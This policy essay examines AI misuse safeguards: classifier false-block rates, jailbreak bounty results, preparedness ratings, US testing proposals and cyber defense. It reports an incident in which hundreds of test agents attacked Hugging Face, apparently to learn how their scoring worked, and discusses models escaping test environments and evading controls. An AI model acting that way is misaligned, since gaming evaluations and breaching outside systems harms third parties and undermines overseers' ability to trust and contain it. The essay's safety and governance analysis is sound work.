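Now suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches all 10 but wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones. It would block about 5,000 legitimate requests, or about 500 for each malicious request it stops.

The filter in this example is accurate by most standards, but malicious requests are so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces far more false blocks than correct ones. Only about one in 500 blocked requests is malicious, so a block is very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. A developer that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent customers. Reducing the false-block rate therefore matters a great deal to the case for guardrails. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the filter would block about 500 legitimate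 requests instead of 5,000.

### What developers have published about classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

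That version was a prototype that refused many more requests than later ones. A second version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, was more practical. It refused over 95 percent of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. On real traffic, it refused an additional 0.38 percent of requests and raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. The long human test and the modest false-block rate come from different versions, so the 2025 results don't prove that one system could achieve both.

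The 2026 work addresses this gap. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but took 50 percent more computation. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, so that the exchange classifier handled only about 10 percent of the traffic. In the final system, a probe does the first check. It adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes, and it sent only about 5.5 percent of the traffic on for further checking.

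The table gives their results for the four designs. A "serious weakness" is a method that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
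| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. At that price, a large developer would struggle to argue that it can't afford classifiers, although training and testing them costs extra.

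The size of the improvement in false blocks is uncertain because it depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, comparing 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05 percent was measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, while the system ran in the background.

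The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate, so the ranking of the last three designs could easily change with further testing. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though experts outside the bounty program found some for the design before it. All the lead researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the product they were testing.

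An average false-block rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most. A virologist might trigger a biology classifier every day, while someone planning a holiday almost never will. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI with a set of harmful and harmless requests. The safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7 percent of the harmless requests, up from 1 percent. The test requests aren't typical traffic, so this rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05 percent. The results do suggest that stronger protection still inconveniences legitimate users, even when it takes little computing power.

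### When a model gets stronger guardrails

Because guardrails inconvenience legitimate users, developers reserve the strictest ones for models that reach a set level of danger. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Such thresholds also have support beyond the American companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommends setting them in advance for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

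OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

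OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and Critical in cybersecurity. For the High rating, the company used four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared most of the scores with those of experts. Astra scored 56 percent on questions about failed virology experiments, above the 31 percent threshold based on strong human experts. It also passed a test on unpublished laboratory procedures, but failed one on published procedures.

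On the remaining test, the result depended on how refusals were counted. Astra scored 63 percent, below the threshold of 80, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may know an answer it declines to give, and this raised the score to 90 percent. This caution is sensible, because otherwise a developer could train a model to refuse more and conclude from its lower score that it needed fewer guardrails.

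The Critical rating also required judgment. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI chose the higher rating even though Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Because of that choice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The rating also applies before release, so the company had to isolate the model more strictly and monitor its own staff's use of it. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, rated only High in cybersecurity and received the safeguards OpenAI had designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

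The weak point is that OpenAI makes every decision in this process, from writing the thresholds and choosing the tests to deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group reviews a fuller report, which the company keeps confidential because it could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but the public has to take its conclusion about the safeguards largely on trust.

### The objection that companies can loosen their own rules

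Anthropic's version of such a framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy has affected the company's products. Sharma and colleagues developed the first Constitutional Classifiers as part of Anthropic's commitments under it. But in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

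The reason was competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, companies with weaker guardrails may release equally dangerous models, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the industry behaves. This argument is serious, especially since a guardrail protects only the model it belongs to, but every developer can make it. If each will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, nobody pauses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Each company also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

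Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker framework that contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including very aggressive filtering for biology. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

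The new policy relies more on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February 19, 2026, to build a method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounty programs for its biological weapons classifiers. A goal with a deadline is easier to check than a general promise to be careful. But Anthropic set the goal and wrote the assessment itself. It can also change its goals when it likes, though it keeps a public record of the changes.

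Voluntary rules can also become stricter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before it went public. At the end of that month, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January for more time to improve its guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay had already helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

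The same announcement shows the limits of acting alone. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic committed itself to 14 days. Although that rule concerns the speed of AI development and has little to do with misuse, developers face the same incentive with guardrails. The developer bears the delay and loses the customers whose requests it blocks, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know that an attack on them failed. Even a company that takes the danger seriously will therefore do less by itself than it would like everyone to do together.

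This objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on developers' promises than against guardrails themselves. A law could set minimum guardrails that developers must keep even when a competitor catches up, and compulsory audits could check that the guardrails exist and work. Few governments are ready to do this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how developers deploy models.

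## The case for government testing before release

When a developer tests its own model, the company that would lose money from a delay also decides whether the results justify one. Government testing before release would separate those roles. Its supporters disagree about whether developers should be allowed to decline. The Trump administration favors a voluntary version, which relies on invitations from officials and promises from companies. Several members of Congress want a mandatory version that would let the government block a model that officials judge too dangerous.

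The proposals combine tests, audits and licenses in different ways. A test measures what a model can do. An audit checks whether the developer has a sound safety plan and follows it. A license makes release depend on official approval, so even a developer with reassuring test results has to wait for a decision.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Section 3 of the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark to measure a model's cyber capabilities. The agencies must then design a framework through which a developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. If it does, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of early access.

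The order gives officials no power to refuse a release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to Section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." With that wording, the administration rejected an idea then circulating in Washington for an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

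The benchmark may prove the most useful part of the order. Unlike the proxies that bills use to define frontier models, it measures the dangerous ability itself, so a model that hacks well could qualify whatever its size. The NYU Stern center considers this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify if it was poor at hacking.

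The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September. Shortly before the framework was final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether developers could really decline. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

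Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from preparing a model for it, but there is much less reason to keep the testing procedure secret. A developer planning a release needs to know whether the rules apply, and the public needs to see the rules to judge whether officials follow them.

### Releases that officials have already restricted

Ten days after Trump signed the order, US export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models, including Fable, then its latest. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

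On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the August framework as voluntary in name only.

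Officials cut off access to one company's models after release and limited who could use another's at launch. Both restrictions came before the framework was final, and the first rested on export law. Public evidence of two cases in one month doesn't show that officials decide on every release, but the practice seems to have continued after June. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as effectively formalizing the administration's current approach.

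The legal basis for such approvals is weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a licensing system, because the order cited no existing statute that would allow one. A court would probably block an attempt to enforce such a system. But a company that sells to the government and depends on its export decisions may prefer a short delay to a lawsuit.

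### The accord and its first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, takes another approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to four layers of protection, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
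- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor independently checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers more dangers than the June benchmark, including models that act without authorization. However, under the accord companies check themselves and hire others to check them, and the government does no testing. The accord is only a page long and has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding."

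On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that the group has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at about February 1, 2027.

The group met with the companies on December 3 and announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They have until January 31 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have their board committees meet by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for adopting standards. This gives the auditors a chance to influence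 the standards, but a company could also meet the December deadline before anyone knows what the audit will check.

### The argument for keeping testing voluntary

A voluntary system can start quickly. Within a few weeks of the June order, the government had influenced the release of two of the most powerful models. Six months later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Officials can also revise a voluntary test as soon as it becomes outdated, whereas a law that describes the test in detail could keep developers and officials busy with an obsolete one.

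Cooperation, as under Anthropic's agreement with CAISI, may also produce better information. If a bad result could block a product, a developer's lawyers would have reason to disclose only what the law required. Testers need more than that, including what the developer knows about which parts of a model behave strangely and which safeguards its own staff have broken.

Voluntary testing could also serve as a trial period. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* notes that the accord allows for its measures to become law later. By then, Congress would know what an audit costs and which problems it finds. Until then, existing law may help hold companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised independent audits and then ignored them might face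 a similar investigation.

These advantages depend largely on developers being free to say no, and the June restrictions make that doubtful. If officials can hold back a release when they choose, developers bear many of the burdens of licensing without knowing the standards they have to meet.

### The argument for making testing compulsory

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that voluntary promises can't survive competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he cited "too much profit motive" and an industry-wide collective action problem in a speech on October 8. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A law would reduce the problem by delaying every American competitor equally, though a Chinese developer could still move ahead.

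A law would also bind companies that have not signed the accord. The accord covers only its six signatories, so another company that builds an equally capable model next year could ignore it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, oversight will get harder while a voluntary system matures.

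Developers might also benefit, because a statute could state what officials must show before they block a model, how long they may take and which court can overrule them. Anthropic, which had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, has since proposed a law that would let only a federal judge order a suspension.

### What the main bills would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. The bill would require developers of frontier models to disclose details of their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Developers would also have to let independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the government, review their work. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict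 a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's revision, which she outlined on November 19, would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by early December.

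Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three strongest, because it has no binding federal safety standards. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft it is based on would have auditors judge whether a company's protections were adequate. Without a common standard, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same protections.

Schiff introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3. It would create a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the evaluations, as under FRONTIER. Until a decision is made, the developer would have to wait, whereas FRONTIER would let it release the model unless the government intervenes.

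The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

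The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill provides a way to respond to danger but does little to find it before release.

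Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would review each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and capable of causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

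The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that published summaries leave open.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or audits | What can be blocked, and by whom | Start date | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Licensed private auditors | Development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk; commerce secretary | — | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
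| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Frontier developers | Licensed private auditors | Dangerous models; federal government | — | Overrides weaker laws and keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Any covered release without approval; new Commerce Department regulator | — | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of unacceptably dangerous models; commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Keeps stronger laws |
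| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the prior year | No testing program | Operation of a system after an incident; Homeland Security | Rules due 90 days after enactment | —; Lieu opposes a federal ceiling |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Release or use that poses an imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold; federal judge at Commerce's request | — | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

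The coverage shown for Anthropic's draft comes from the company's June policy framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the draft on that framework.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This would address the worry that companies would tell testers as little as possible.

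Two Washington Democrats have proposed newer plans. Senator Maria Cantwell wants continuous testing by government and independent experts, with audits before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and require every AI company to obtain a federal charter. Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Lawmakers have neither the time nor the technical staff to judge individual companies.

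### Illustration: one unreleased model under each proposal

A hypothetical developer earns $600 million a year, all of it from AI. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and its engineers use the model for several months before release.

The June order would not require the developer to do anything. The developer could ask for a review, and the answer would depend on the classified benchmark. The accord would apply only if the developer chose to sign it.

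FRONTIER would probably apply. The June draft set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The model is at three times the computing threshold, and the company's revenue is $100 million above the revenue threshold. If FRONTIER keeps these thresholds, the developer will have to undergo audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could also restrict its development work before release, but no official would have to test the model before the engineers started using it.

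MONITOR would require approval before release, so its main protection would not cover the months of internal use. SAFE would require tests before internal use began, but the law would probably come too late for this model. If SAFE became law on March 1, 2027, most of its measures would take effect around September 1, 2028. Until then, the government would have to rely on emergency orders.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover the model before release. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only if they meet two tests, one for training cost and one for revenue. The model would meet the first test. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training would take about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $417 million, far above the bill's $100 million threshold. But an unreleased model has no revenue, and even after release,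 this one model would have to bring in $500 million in a year, or five-sixths of the company's current revenue, before the bill applied.

Anthropic's draft would cover the developer if the model counted as very large. Evaluators would review the developer, and the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop even internal use of the model. The department would first need evidence that the danger was imminent and large enough to meet the draft's threshold.

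Now suppose the developer earns only $50 million but spends $2 billion a year on research. The June draft's duties for large developers would not apply to it, though its model would be just as capable. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of the research spending. Anthropic's proposal is stricter on this point, which is sensible because a well-funded new company may build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

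### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

On July 21, 2026, two days before lawmakers introduced FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

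A test scheduled just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have covered the attack either, because the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But that argument might not be enough, because the bill also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

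Exempting tests from incident reporting is reasonable because developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to study it. A law that required them to report every alarming result would discourage them from looking for such behavior and overwhelm officials with reports of contained tests that had gone as planned.

But the reason for the exemption no longer applies when a test harms someone outside it. Congress could exempt what happens inside an isolated test environment and require a report whenever a model escapes or affects another organization's systems. Developers could still run alarming tests, while Hugging Face and the government would have a right to know about an escape.

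Some of the other proposals come closer to this. The June draft defined "critical safety incidents" to include loss of control and the failure of measures meant to reduce risk. SAFE would make OpenAI liable to a company that its model attacked without instructions, and SAFE's tests before internal use might have revealed weak isolation. Cantwell's plan, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, lists agents that escape secure test environments among the risks federal standards should address.

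Anthropic's draft also covers models that evade their developers' controls, but its threshold is very high. Baker Botts observed in early November that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The threshold concerns foreseeable risk, so a judge wouldn't have to wait for damage to occur. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not convince a judge that a far worse one was imminent.

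Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded from the summer's escapes that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate, and more government knowledge of how companies use models internally. These measures would probably help more with such incidents than another test just before release.

### Speed

RANE warned that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Delay also has a security downside when the model is useful to defenders. If a review holds back a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and software companies also have to wait to use it.

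The length of the delay depends on when testing starts. If officials first see a model when it is finished, their tests can add weeks to its release. Evaluators inside the company could test early versions while the developer ran its own checks. A fixed deadline would also limit the delay. If the testers missed it, the developer could release the model unless they had shown a specific danger. But an understaffed agency might let dangerous models through because it ran out of time.

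Legislation is a more serious source of delay. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber between late June and November 2026. SAFE's 18-month waiting period is more than three times longer than that period, which is why Hashim and colleagues consider time the bill's biggest problem. Congress could shorten the delay by making the reporting duties take effect immediately and exempting the new regulator from some of the usual rulemaking procedures.

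Trump opposes rules that he thinks would hinder the industry, and he could veto any of these bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With exactly 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. The compulsory version therefore probably needs either Trump's support or many more Republicans than the one who sponsors SAFE.

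### Expertise and security clearances

Developers understand their models better than any outside tester does. They know how they trained a model and which tools make it more capable, and they can pay salaries that the government struggles to match. Officials working alone might miss dangerous abilities or mistake harmless behavior for a threat. CAISI may also lack the money to build a strong team.

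But government has knowledge that developers lack, as Graham told Congress. Its weapons experts, for example, can recognize a dangerous answer that an engineer would overlook. The bills try to combine the two kinds of expertise. FRONTIER and MONITOR would draw on private specialists, while SAFE would put government evaluators beside the developer's own staff. SAFE has the advantage that an evaluator who watches a model develop learns more than one who sees it for a few weeks.

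Security clearances complicate both arrangements. A private auditor without cleared staff can't run a classified test, and a developer's engineers may be unable to learn why their model failed one. If officials told a company only that its model was too good at cyberattacks, the engineers wouldn't know which safeguard to strengthen. Clearances can take a long time to get, and allowing only cleared firms to audit would favor established defense contractors over small research groups.

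Dividing the work between cleared officials and private auditors would ease the problem. The officials could run the few tests that depend on secret knowledge, while the auditors examined the developer's safety plans, monitoring and incident records. Each developer would need a small cleared team to receive detailed results. The government could also publish the procedure and the final decision without revealing any test questions. Outsiders still could not check the secret tests, so a judge or an inspector with clearance would need to hear appeals.

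### Regulatory capture

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. Anthropic's draft raises an obvious concern about capture because it would regulate the company that wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than FRONTIER. The draft's high threshold and its ban on suspensions by other agencies would protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June.

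Companies can also use strict rules against smaller competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may exploit safety concerns to build a "moat" around their businesses. The revenue thresholds partly address this by exempting most small developers. A company approaching a threshold would still face a sudden rise in costs, so FRONTIER's duties, which vary with size, are preferable to a single cutoff.

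A more immediate problem is that private auditors can have a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. An evaluator who reported serious dangers would get paid this year but might lose next year's contract. The government could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. The accord's signatories have agreed only to hire outside auditors, which leaves this conflict unresolved.

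Government evaluators avoid that problem, but they may hope for a job at the company they inspect. Political pressure is another danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that vets models before release could demand concessions unrelated to safety, because it controls when a company can start earning revenue. An unpublished framework makes such demands easy to hide. Clear legal criteria and a right to challenge decisions in court would limit these demands, and Congress could provide both without adopting a threshold as high as Anthropic's.

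## The case for investing in cyber defense

Testing laws apply only to certain developers, and a guardrail restrains only the users of one model. Advocates of cyber defense therefore assume that attackers will get a capable model anyway, by downloading one, stealing one or copying one through distillation. They want defenders to use such models first, so that companies find and fix the flaws in their software before attackers look for them.

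ARTEX, an AI hacking program that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to stop such tools from spreading. According to an FBI advisory relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026), it lets people with little technical skill break into many targets at machine speed, sometimes gaining privileged access less than three hours after first contact. The engineer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but it kept spreading. Guardrails can still be useful, because if ARTEX relies on a commercial model, that model's developer may be able to block it.

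The Singapore Consensus estimates that models anyone can download lag restricted models by 3 to 12 months. How long defenders can stay ahead depends on this gap. The head start helps only if companies can fix their software and get the fixes to customers before it ends.

### The path from flaw to patch

Suppose engineers can control a water utility's pumps from home through a program with a flaw that lets anyone log in without a password. A researcher, perhaps using an AI model, notices the program behaving oddly. Someone then has to reproduce the fault and work out what an intruder could do with it, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless or already known.

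The researcher then privately tells the program's maker about the flaw and agrees to keep it secret for a time, often about 90 days. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives the maker time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Coordination is harder when the flaw is in a component that dozens of companies build into their products, since they all need to be ready on the same day.

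The maker's engineers find the cause, write a patch and test whether the pumps still respond correctly with it installed. They may need several versions for customers who run older releases. The maker then publishes the patch with a notice, and attackers can compare the old and new programs to find the flaw. AI speeds up that comparison too, so a utility that delays installing the patch is in more danger after publication than before.

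Finally, someone at the utility has to see the notice, know that the utility uses the program, test the patch on its own equipment, and find a time when the pumps can be off.

A longer head start gives defenders more time to install a patch, but it doesn't help those whose equipment can't run it. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the program, and 200 of them can never install the patch because their equipment is too old. Disclosure and repair take three months, and in each month after that, half of the unpatched utilities that can install the patch do so. If attackers get an equally capable model after three months, all 1,000 utilities are exposed. If they get it after six months, 300 are exposed, and after twelve months, about 202, nearly all of them utilities with old equipment.

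### More flaws than engineers can repair

Until recently, few people could find serious software flaws. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the June 4 House hearing that Hendrix transcribed, said that finding one in widely used software once took skilled researchers months. The Singapore Consensus reports that the number of flaws found in some critical software has risen by more than 1,000 percent, which means at least eleven times as many to repair.

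A hypothetical team can repair 25 flaws a month and used to receive 20 genuine reports a month. If reports increase elevenfold to 220 a month, its backlog will grow by 195 a month and reach 1,170 after six months. If the team repairs flaws in order of arrival, the newest will wait almost four years. But if only 5 percent of the flaws are serious and the team can identify them, it can repair all 11 serious ones each month and still have time for 14 others.

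AI can also help repair flaws. A team with a tool like Google's CodeMender might repair far more than 25 a month. But someone still has to decide whether a patch is safe to send to hospitals, and reviewers are scarce too. Ogles said AI is already writing software faster than human reviewers can check it, which will also add new flaws.

AI speeds up repair most where one organization controls the whole process, from finding a flaw to installing the fix. Anthropic was able to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems this autumn partly because it didn't have to disclose them to another company or wait for customers to install anything. A company that sells software to thousands of hospitals has to disclose problems to other companies and wait for the hospitals to install its fixes.

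### Early access for about 50 companies

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the main test of giving defenders a head start. Ogles told the June hearing that "roughly 50 large companies" had received the most advanced model so that they could find and fix flaws before adversaries did. He didn't name the model, but his description fits Mythos Preview.

Starting with large companies makes sense if they supply software to everyone else. When a company fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital that installs the patch benefits without using Mythos. Banks are another priority because so many people depend on them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the Fed works closely with the financial sector to understand how firms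 use AI to find and patch flaws.

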